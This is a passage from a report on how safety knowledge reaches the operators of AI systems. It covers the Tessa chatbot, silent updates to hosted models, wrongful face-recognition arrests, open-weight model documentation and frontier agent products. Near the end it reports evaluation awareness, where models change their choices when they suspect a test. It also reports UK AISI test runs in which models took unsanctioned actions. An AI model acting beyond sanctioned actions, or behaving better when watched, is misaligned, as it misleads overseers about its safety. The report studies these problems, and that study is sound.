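NEDA lost track of Tessa at the last of the six steps, keeping knowledge current. The researchers had built a chatbot that couldn't write its own answers, and NEDA had learned this and relied on it. A structured handoff in February 2022, with NEDA repeating everything back, would have confirmed a fact that stopped being true within the year. (A judgement about a frontier model's risks can go out of date in the same way when a new generation replaces the one that the developer assessed.)

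To prevent this, Cass would have had to tell NEDA what was changing, which test results would no longer apply and what to check again. The notice below is invented.

| Part of the notice | Invented text for Tessa |
|---|---|
| What changes | "From 1 October, Tessa will write its own answers to users' questions. Until now it has used only prewritten replies. The eight sessions stay the same." |
| Which tests no longer apply | "The 2021 trial and the researchers' transcript review covered prewritten replies only. Don't cite them as evidence that the new answers are safe." |
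| What to recheck | "Ask Tessa about calories, weighing and losing weight, including as a user who says she has an eating disorder. Have a specialist read the answers. Then review transcripts monthly." |
| What you can decide | "We won't switch the feature on until you agree. You can keep the scripted version." |

The table's last row matters as much as the others, because an operator that hears about a change only afterwards has already exposed its users to it. Maxwell and the psychologist each got weight-loss advice in a single conversation, so a specialist at NEDA checking the change might well have found the problem in an afternoon. Thompson said in June 2023 that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content, which they could have done before the change if they had been notified.

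### Silent updates to hosted models

Many operators now depend on a model that runs on another company's computers. Their software requests the model by name. The name may be an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer model at any time, or it may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version. An operator that requests a snapshot by its exact name has "pinned" the model.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers publish about such changes.

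| Practice | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publish release notes | 8 |
| Document a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publish a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model in service is the one in the safety report | 0 |

One person did all the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. An operator that tested the model at the beginning and never read the release notes would have been in NEDA's position.

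Pinning would have prevented that, but a pin may cover only the model, not the filters and hidden instructions around it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filtering to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service lacks. The change to Tessa was similar in that it added a new component alongside the old scripts. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose changes to such components within a fixed period, even when the model stays the same.

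Pinned model versions also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, so an operator's deadline depended on where it bought access. A retirement notice gives the operator a date by which it must test a replacement. The operator loses that protection if the host redirects the old name to another model, as Groq does for some Llama models.

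Operators can also look for changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of its reply. These vary slightly from hour to hour, but a large, sudden shift suggests that something has changed. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 models. All but three affected open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Even a published model, then, may change when another company hosts it. When asked about suspected changes, two providers did not answer and two said they could not share details.

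The method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. That was true of 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway. The method also can't show whether a change matters. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the system splits text into pieces.

Other studies show that behaviour can change in ways that matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same alias. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A better-known comparison found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that those were openly different versions. The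 comparison is therefore evidence that updates change behaviour, but not that anyone hid the updates.

Even researchers who are watching a chatbot closely may not know why it changed. Claude's replies became more personable during data collection for *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a study of chatbots' answers about eating and appearance. The researchers could only speculate that an update was the reason.

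*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators treat a new model version like any other software update, with automatic tests that block it until it meets their standards for safety and performance. This is sensible for an operator that can stay on the old version while it tests the new one. NEDA couldn't have done so, because Cass controlled which version ran.

None of these studies measured whether notices prevent harm. Abraham and Bucknall scored what providers disclose, and Chauvin and colleagues detected changes. The Tessa case gives some reason to think a notice would have helped, but mainly because Thompson said after the scandal that NEDA would have refused the upgrade. A provider could test this by sending a detailed notice to a random half of its customers before an update and its usual release notes to the rest. It would then count how many customers in each group retested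 their products and how many harmful answers reached their users.

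## Face recognition in police work: use limits that arrive and are ignored

Unlike NEDA, which relied on an outdated description of Tessa, the Detroit detective who sought a warrant for Robert Williams in 2019 had accurate information about face recognition. The report that named Williams as a possible match carried a warning, in capital letters, that the match did not identify anyone and was no basis for an arrest. Williams still spent about 30 hours in jail for a theft he had nothing to do with.

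The information had passed through several organizations. DataWorks Plus supplied the search software, which ran matching algorithms from two other companies. The Michigan State Police operated the software, and detectives in Detroit used the results.

### How a face search works

Police use face recognition to identify a person in a photo, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the face in this "probe image" into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with templates of mugshots or driving-licence photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the operator sees the highest-scoring photos in order. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), written for Williams's lawyers, explains that a score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. Algorithms also use different scales, so no single score counts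 as a match on all of them.

According to NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, a search generally has two settings: how many candidates to return, and a threshold that a candidate's score must reach. Without a threshold, the software fills the list however weak the resemblance, so a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a full list of other people.

Even with a threshold, a large database will contain lookalikes. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million photos of other people when the probe image is good, and one in 100,000 when it is poor (both rates are invented).

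| Photos in the database | Wrong candidates per search, good image | Wrong candidates per search, poor image |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1 | 10 |
| 10 million | 10 | 100 |
| 50 million | 50 | 500 |

Searching ten million photos with a good image would return about ten strangers, and might not return the culprit. Real false positive rates also differ between groups. King cites federal tests in which false positives were often 10 to more than 100 times as common for some groups as for others, and his own research found more of them for African Americans.

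Vendors can point to impressive test results. *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (King, 2023) quotes a federal report that put the best algorithms' miss rate at about 0.1% with good portraits and 12 million people in the database. A miss here means that the software failed to rank the right person first when he was in the database, so the rate doesn't apply when a detective has a blurry image of somebody who may not be in the database.

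### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Five months later, Detroit police sent stills from the security video to the state police, where an analyst searched about 49 million photos with two algorithms. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates, the same number it gave whenever it returned any. An expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams was ninth on one list, and the analyst picked it out by eye.

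There were good reasons to doubt the match. The other algorithm's list did not include Williams. His current licence photo was in the database too, but neither algorithm returned it. A separate search of the FBI's system found nobody. The analyst rated the probe image "poor", and on her form she noted obstructions to eight of the 13 facial features. King estimates that the image had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some of them could work with 35 if the photo was otherwise nearly ideal.

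A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it, and the state police sent Detroit a report. Its warning began "THIS DOCUMENT IS NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" and added that the match was only an investigative lead and that police needed to investigate further to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed for Williams, the report omitted the similarity score and the other candidates. Detroit therefore received the intended-use limit without some of the information that would have shown how weak this match was, and nobody there asked for it.

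The detective, Donald Bussa, put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor. She had not been in the store and had seen the thief only on the same video. The complaint alleges that another detective had already told her about the face match, and that she compared the six photos with a still from the video. She chose Williams. Bussa asked for a warrant the same day, writing that face recognition "came back with a hit" and, according to the complaint, leaving out that she was not an eyewitness. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience.

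Bussa now had a face recognition match and a lineup identification, but the identification added almost nothing to the match. A lineup is a fair test only if an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people in it do. The software had selected Williams from millions of photos because he resembled the man in the video. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this "a rigged lineup".

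Independent evidence needed to come from a source other than the thief's face. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but nobody checked. Police did not collect fingerprints or DNA from the store. They had a licence plate from other thefts that Bussa suspected the same man had committed, but nothing connected it to Williams. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. Bussa tried to arrange for staff to view a lineup, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court.

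Most of these are one side's allegations, and Detroit settled without admitting liability. But James Craig, the police chief at the time, apologised rather than defending the investigation. ClickOnDetroit's *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (2020) reports that he was considering disciplinary action.

Detroit had also changed its rules while the case was open. By the time officers arrested Williams in January 2020, the department no longer allowed face searches for non-violent thefts. According to the complaint, it didn't apply the new rules to leads it already had.

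### How often police skip the checks

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) shows that Detroit was not unusual. The newspaper identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policies.

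That is 65% of the departments with usable records, not 65% of arrests. A department counted if it had made even one arrest without corroboration, and departments that kept good records and shared them may differ from the rest. An arrest without corroboration can also turn out to be right. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty.

The Post also found eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after face matches. Officers had failed to check alibis in six of those cases and to collect key evidence in five, according to Fortune (2025). In one of the eight cases, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque.

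Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail over an assault on a security guard near St. Louis. The face search program's manual stated that an image "needs to be high quality", and written city policy warned officers not to rely on a match alone. Despite both limits, detectives used a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, then steered the victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, towards Gatlin's photo.

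The count has risen since. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list 14 people whom police wrongly arrested after false matches. At least seven of them were arrested after a lineup that the match had tainted. The list leaves out Vernau, whose match was correct, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested in 2024 over a cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. Nobody knows the true total, because police rarely disclose that they used face recognition. The number of searches they run is also unknown, so we can't calculate an error rate from the known cases.

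Kimberlee Williams, the most recent name on the list, lived in Oklahoma and spent six months in jail. In her case, information was lost as it was passed along. After a series of frauds at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed a suspect's picture to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the mailing list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. They could hardly follow a warning about face matches without knowing that they had a face match.

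However, ACLU of Maryland points out in a letter urging a stricter policy that police had received a warning in most of the known cases. Courts may give officers a stronger reason to heed such warnings. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the Florence detective. Florence's policy already treated matches only as leads. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and declined to give the detective immunity at this stage.

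### The case for face searches

Police argue that a lead is valuable even if it is often wrong, because a detective with no suspect can check a few names but can't check a whole state. Craig kept the software after apologising to Williams, and pointed to an arrest in a 2019 triple shooting. Police also credit face recognition with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Federal investigators also collected phone location data and social media posts, which is roughly how a lead is supposed to work. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions, though the Post does not report how many began with a face match.

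Mistaken identification is also much older than the software. A witness picked the wrong person in 986 of the American cases that have ended in exoneration since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. A face match that prompts police to check phone records could well be safer than an eyewitness identification that nobody questions.

The argument depends on police doing the checking. It also lacks important evidence about how accurate the technology is in ordinary police use, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that nobody has independently tested this.

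### Limits in the settings

A vendor can recommend a threshold, but the customer usually controls it. Amazon advised police to use a threshold of 99% with Rekognition, its face-matching service. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told Gizmodo that it did not set or use one. This advice can't protect anyone if the software shows officers the top candidates regardless of their scores.

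Michigan's search worked much the same way. King concludes that the state police had either turned the threshold off or set it so low that the list always filled up. The analyst could see the scores on her screen but testified that she did not use them when comparing faces. King never saw Williams's score but suspects it was well within the range of a false match.

He recommends an automatic check that rejects bad images before the search. Most commercial systems have one, but customers can turn it off. If Michigan's system had required at least 35 pixels between the eyes, it would have rejected the Shinola image, and there would have been no warning for detectives to ignore. The check would not have helped Vernau, whose image was good enough to pass, and police would lose some correct leads. Vendors could at least ship the software with the check switched on and record who disables it.

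### Detroit's rules since 2024

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a $300,000 payment and new police rules. The rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce the settlement for four years.

| Step | Williams's case | Rule since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A shoplifting case and a poor image | Analysts must reject unsuitable images, and any crime other than serious violence or first-degree home invasion |
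| Report on the match | A general warning | The warning, plus the image's defects and the number and dates of the person's other photos in the database |
| Lineup | A contractor who had seen only the video | Only for witnesses who saw the suspect in person, and only after a supervisor confirms independent evidence |
| Arrest or warrant | Approval from a timekeeping sergeant | Written approval from two commanders, and evidence beyond the match and a lineup |

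Sign-offs alone had already failed to prevent a mistaken arrest. After Williams's arrest, Detroit adopted a policy with "three independent sign offs", according to a police statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In February 2023, officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the video was not visibly pregnant. According to Biometric Update, the police chief told the city's oversight board that a supervisor had reviewed the case and officers had followed proper procedure.

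He may have been right about the procedure. Under a rule that a match can't be the only basis for an arrest, a detective can comply by adding a lineup. The 2024 rules close that gap by requiring more than a match and a lineup.

A detective who has a suspect and wants to close the case can ignore a printed warning without anybody noticing. Under the new rules, he can't hold the lineup until a supervisor has seen other evidence, and he can't request the warrant until two commanders have signed a form. The form has boxes for evidence such as a DNA match or phone records, and a choice between "approved" and "denied". He must also attach the report on the face recognition match to the warrant request, so prosecutors can see the match's weaknesses. The penalty for breaking the rules is dismissal. A careless commander could still tick a box for weak evidence, but he would have to sign the form.

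The evidence that the rules work is very weak. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests in Detroit, none of them after the settlement. But the last, Woodruff's, came 16 months before it, so the gap in cases began under the old policy. Cases also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, and the ACLU took up her case about five years later. The settlement required an audit of arrests that followed face matches, but only up to August 2023, so the audit can measure only the old practice. The approval forms would be more useful, because an auditor could count how often commanders marked a request "denied" and check what evidence the detectives had in the cases they approved.

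## Open-weight models: what reaches those who download and adapt them

A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up most of the control that a vendor selling face recognition software to the police keeps. The vendor knows who its customers are and can change the settings it ships. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, change them and publish the result, and the company rarely finds out who did. It has to pass on what it knows about the model's dangers in documents, which include a model card, a licence and sometimes a use policy that lists prohibited uses.

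The largest collection of such models is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2.9 million public models there. Many are adaptations of other models, or adaptations of adaptations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) sorted 1.86 million of the site's models into family trees. One of the smaller families it describes, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over several generations.

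### Gemma, from release to product

Someone who downloads Gemma, the general-purpose family behind MedGemma, from Google can find its model card, Gemma's own licence and a Prohibited Use Policy that rules out sexually explicit content, among other things. The licence requires anyone who passes on Gemma, or a model derived from it, to include a copy of the agreement.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma to answer customers' questions and uploads the result. The developer writes a new card and chooses a licence label for the new model's own page. Laufer and colleagues found that when adapted models drop the Gemma licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences with no limits on use. Someone who finds only the adapted model would reasonably assume that they can use it for anything.

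Next, another person may convert the model to a format that stores its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on an ordinary computer. The converted copy has its own page and model card. Conversion doesn't have to lose much documentation, though. The 269 models that scored highest for documentation in Erfan and colleagues' study included many converted copies of models such as MedGemma.

Finally, a software company builds the model into a product. Its programmers can load the model by name in a line of code, and the product's users may never see the page on Hugging Face. The card, the licence and the use policy may all fail to reach these users, who then have only what the company decides to tell them.

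### Measured losses along the way

Nobody seems to have traced one model family's documents from the original release to the applications built on it, but researchers have measured parts of that path across Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues compared adapted models with their parents. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into applications on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether applications kept the copyright notices that even permissive licences require.

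| Step | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model to adapted model | Same licence as the parent | 85% of 320,065 pairs |
| Model to adapted model | Length of the card | About half the parent's, on average |
| Model to application | Licence written for AI models, often with use limits | 0.4% kept it |
| Model to application | Copyright notice of a model with complete licence documents | 5.75% of 2,104 links kept it |

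The 85% figure overstates how safe the first step is, because many parent models have permissive licences with few conditions to lose. Most of the licences that changed went from restrictive to permissive.

The shorter cards are harder to interpret because Laufer and colleagues measured only length, which doesn't show how many warnings disappeared. About 30% of adapted models have cards labeled as automatically generated, which suggests that nobody spent long on them. But a short card may be enough if it links to the parent model's card and the reader follows the link. The card can't provide that link if the adapted model's parent isn't listed. Only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face list a base model, although some of the others don't have one.

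The 0.4% also needs care, because an application's licence may cover only the developer's own code, and an application that loads a model by name doesn't necessarily distribute a copy of it. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict anyway, because licences written for AI models commonly require applications to include the original terms. On that basis, 35.5% of the links between models and applications conflict with the model's licence. With the European Union's table of compatible licences, which doesn't account for AI licences, the figure is 3.2%. Most of the difference comes from permissively licensed applications that use models with AI licences. These make up 85% of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Whichever reading a court preferred, someone who checks only the application's licence won't learn that the model has use limits.

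A copyright notice is usually a line or two that a developer only has to copy, so the 5.75% is a discouraging sign that longer warnings won't be passed on. Developers might take more trouble over a warning that their customers need. Hardly any models had complete documents to pass on, and 95.8% of the 4,077 models with a permissive label lacked the text of the licence, so a few popular models could account for many of the 2,104 links.

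A model card passed on unchanged can still mislead, because fine-tuning may change the behaviour it describes. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight related models with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on requests for harmful help and similar tests. The related models scored 4.9 points lower for safety on average, with results ranging from 17 points lower to 6 points higher. The lowest scorer was the base model from which Meta had made the Instruct version. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. Four relatives of one of Alibaba's Qwen models showed no average drop.

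Han and Takahashi picked these models by hand and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the averages are a poor guide to a typical adaptation. The wide range is more informative, since it means an operator can't tell from Meta's card how safe an adapted model will be. The adapted model's own card may not help either, because some of the models had cards without safety notes.

### What the cards contain to begin with

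Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85% named a licence and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had a use policy.

Among very popular models, those with more downloads did not have fuller documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many of these keywords and Qwen few. The comparison did not include obscure models, so it doesn't show whether their cards are worse.

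Qwen models make up another 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them but didn't pass it on to the people downloading them. The models' cards and licences don't mention the policy, so Chae and colleagues didn't count these models in the 21.2%. The policy may not bind downloaders anyway, because most Qwen models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which already gives broad permission to use them.

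The figures on safety content measure whether certain words appear, which is a poor guide to quality. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords based on a US government list of AI risks. The two most common topics were information security, in 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, in 256. But the keywords for both topics include "capabilities", so a card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" could count towards both.

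Chae and colleagues object to vagueness about testing as well as vague warnings. Many safety sections don't explain how the developer tested the model or what weakens its safeguards, such as presenting a harmful request as role-play or working up to it over several messages. An operator needs those details to repeat the tests on its own product. Chae and colleagues don't count how many cards have this fault, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 model cards on Hugging Face for depth and found that they often mentioned limitations and safety evaluation but rarely described them in detail.

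Erfan and colleagues studied a much larger group, 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool that turns a model's page into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of its components and documentation. A company could use such lists to screen hundreds of models automatically.

| Information the tool found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or related datasets | 39% |
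| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero is hard to believe, because *AI Transparency Atlas* found that intended use is a recurring category in cards. The tool probably missed it, and Erfan and colleagues warn that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. The figures for limitations and risk assessments could be too low for the same reason. Even so, a company that relies on the tool won't learn about the limits the tool misses.

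People who document one aspect of a model tend to document others. The tool found documented technical limitations for 49% of the models that had both a research paper and a named dataset, and for 7% of those with neither.

### What developers do when they choose a model

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on existing models. Fourteen described testing a model's safety, although for one this meant asking it a few random questions. Only five mentioned studying information about the model, and eight trusted that the company behind it had followed safe practices.

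An interviewee who didn't mention reading model cards may still read them. Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 developers, but to keep the survey short they asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded reading about the model. The difficulties respondents felt most strongly were poor documentation and a shortage of staff, which tied at 4.26 out of 5.

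Intended-use limits may get less attention than they deserve. Of the eight safety concerns in the survey, developers rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important, though they still gave it 4.21 out of 5. But Gao and colleagues found such use in 31% of the 874 cases they classified from a public database of AI incidents. The cases covered AI of all kinds, and the surveyed developers had not necessarily built any of the systems involved.

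*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face ("producers") and 95 who use such models in their software ("consumers"). Incomplete or unclear documentation was among the top three worries for 32% of consumers but only 18% of producers. Consumers worried most that a model would not perform as claimed. When they can't find the information they need, they search GitHub and research papers, run their own small tests, or give up and choose another model.

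When asked what would help, consumers favoured a compulsory card template and a rule requiring developers to disclose which models they built on. Producers preferred standard names and version numbers, which would make their work easier. The two groups also disagreed about where information belongs. For example, 65% of producers put test results in the README file, while 38% of consumers expect them in the model card. Some of this disagreement must come from confusion over names, since on Hugging Face the README file is the model card.

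Among the producers and consumers who took part in the study by Ajibode and colleagues, only about three in ten in each group had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Only 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited consumers took part, and they may care more about documentation than most.

### Which knowledge survives best

Intended-use limits are probably the information that most reliably reaches people who download and adapt a model, because a developer can put them in a licence, and the licence label usually passes from a model to its adaptations. But most of the popular models in the January sample had no use policy in their documents, and licences with use limits almost disappear when models go into applications.

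Evaluation caveats come second, though the evidence for this is much weaker. Caveats have no document of their own, so they depend on the model card, which tends to get shorter. They also become outdated sooner than use limits. "We tested it mainly in English" may be true of the original model but give no information about an adapted one that nobody has tested.

Information about known failure modes seems the least likely to reach people who download and adapt a model, because developers so rarely describe those failures. Someone who adapts a model can't pass on a warning that the original card left out, and a card written from another card is likely to lose detail, as Liu's chains of agents did.

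The order of the last two is a judgement. No published study seems to have checked whether the warnings on a parent model's card appear on its descendants' cards. Laufer and colleagues have released the data needed for this, including the cards and family links. Finding out what happens inside companies would be harder, because researchers traced applications through public code on GitHub, which doesn't include internal tools such as a bank's. No one has measured what share of the people who download a model read its card.

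### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. The developer would name the models it built on, including any whose outputs it used as training data, and describe how it trained the model to behave safely. It would report how the model responded to direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role-play and gradual escalation, instead of giving a general disclaimer. It would also give the number of test prompts, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the answers. The card has separate spaces for known failures and for anything the developer didn't test.

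Anyone who adapts the model would have to update or replace the card and repeat the safety tests after a significant change. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. This rule makes sense for test results, given how much the related Llama models varied. Limits on use would go in a separate policy, which people can and should copy exactly.

Chae and colleagues would also revise the Apache licence to include the use policy and to refer to a model card where it now refers to a copyright notice. Anyone passing on the model would then presumably have to pass on the card too. Copyright notices often get lost, which suggests that many people would ignore this requirement.

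One objection is that volunteers will not fill in the card. It has dozens of boxes, and answering some of them properly would take days of testing. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 22% of producers said they completely documented more than 80% of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure always or often prevented complete documentation, while few blamed commercial secrecy.

Chae and colleagues answer a related objection, that compulsory disclosure costs a lot and informs nobody, by arguing that readers of model cards have more technical skill than the consumers who ignore privacy notices. That is a reason to expect people to read the cards, but it doesn't address volunteers' lack of time to complete them.

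Hugging Face could do more about missing documentation than the volunteers can. Jewitt and colleagues found both a licence text and a copyright notice in 74.2% of permissively licensed applications on GitHub, but in only 3.2% of permissively licensed models on Hugging Face. They suggest that the sites' design explains the gap, because GitHub users expect a licence file while Hugging Face treats the licence as a label. If so, people tend to supply what a site prompts them to. Ajibode and colleagues recommend making model cards compulsory and having software fill in parts of them from the developer's training files. The software could add the parent model and the training method, but somebody would still have to look for failures.

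A shorter form might work better for volunteers, with questions about which model they started from, what they changed and whether they tested the safety of the result. Even a "no" to the last question would be useful, because an operator would then know to run the tests itself. The full card makes more sense for companies such as Google and Meta, which have the staff to complete it and whose models have thousands of adapted versions. Researchers have tried adding ordinary cards to existing models, but nobody seems to have tested whether developers who receive this safety card build safer products.

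## Frontier models run by others: agent products and the July 2026 test incidents

The leading American laboratories rarely let anyone download their frontier models, the most capable of their time. They host the models themselves or through a cloud company, so they can monitor what customers do, block some requests or withdraw the model. An operator may wrongly assume that the laboratory is handling all the risks.

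### What a business receives

A business that builds on a hosted frontier model gets a programming interface, a guide to using it, a contract with rules on use, and a public system card, which is a long report on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. The guide mostly explains how to get the model to work, so an operator who wants to know how it fails usually has to look in the system card.

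In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model sold in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a request to Fable 5 touched certain subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. A security company could expect it far more often than a travel agency, and Fable 5's test scores would not indicate how good Opus 4.8's answers were. The current versions are divided the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

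The system card for the June models runs to 319 pages, according to a summary in Bike4Mind's documentation, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company relabelled several figures from "Mythos" to "Fable" two days after publication. An operator who had saved the first version would have attributed those results to the wrong form of the model.

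Other caveats are in separate documents. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and referred readers to a separate report for the reasons. That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is more common than Anthropic believes.

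Anthropic measures evaluation awareness, but an operator can't do much with the result. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model had apparently treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the safety results make it look safer than it is, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

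Information also has to get back to the laboratory. Some businesses insist that Anthropic keep none of their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that the company now has a system that automatically monitors for misuse while still keeping none of this data. That may catch a customer who is planning a crime, but if an honest customer's agent goes wrong, the customer will probably still have to tell Anthropic.

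### Agents built on tested models

Many businesses buy a ready-made agent, which combines a model with the tools it needs. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, examined 30 leading agents using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with their developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the findings.

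| Developers have published | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Results of tests by outsiders | 7 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |
| Vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 2 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the underlying model. The Index found no such card from a company that builds its agent on another company's model, although those companies' customers are a step further from the lab that trained the model and have a greater need for a card.

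Agents for business use lacked 63% of the safety information that the researchers looked for, compared with 43% for chat agents. These figures cover only public information, so a large customer may get more under contract. Some developers may also have had no incidents to report. The information is about a year old.

Leon Staufer, who led the update, says that many developers concentrate on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agent. That isn't enough. Suppose a retailer gives an agent access to its customers' emails and its refund system. The laboratory has tested how the model answers questions about refunds, but it doesn't know how large a refund this agent can issue or whether anyone checks it first. A mistake that would only have produced a wrong answer in a chat can now result in a wrong payment. The agent also reads emails from strangers, any of whom could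 try to give it instructions.

Long tasks add to the problem. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in one step out of 1,000, a ten-step test will probably miss it. In a 500-step task, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 39%, if the steps are independent. The retailer chose the tools and permissions, so the retailer or the agent's builder has to test them together with the model.

### What the UK institute knew

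In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident with its own agents. It had told them to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives the totals for seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
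| GPT-5.6 Sol (from OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

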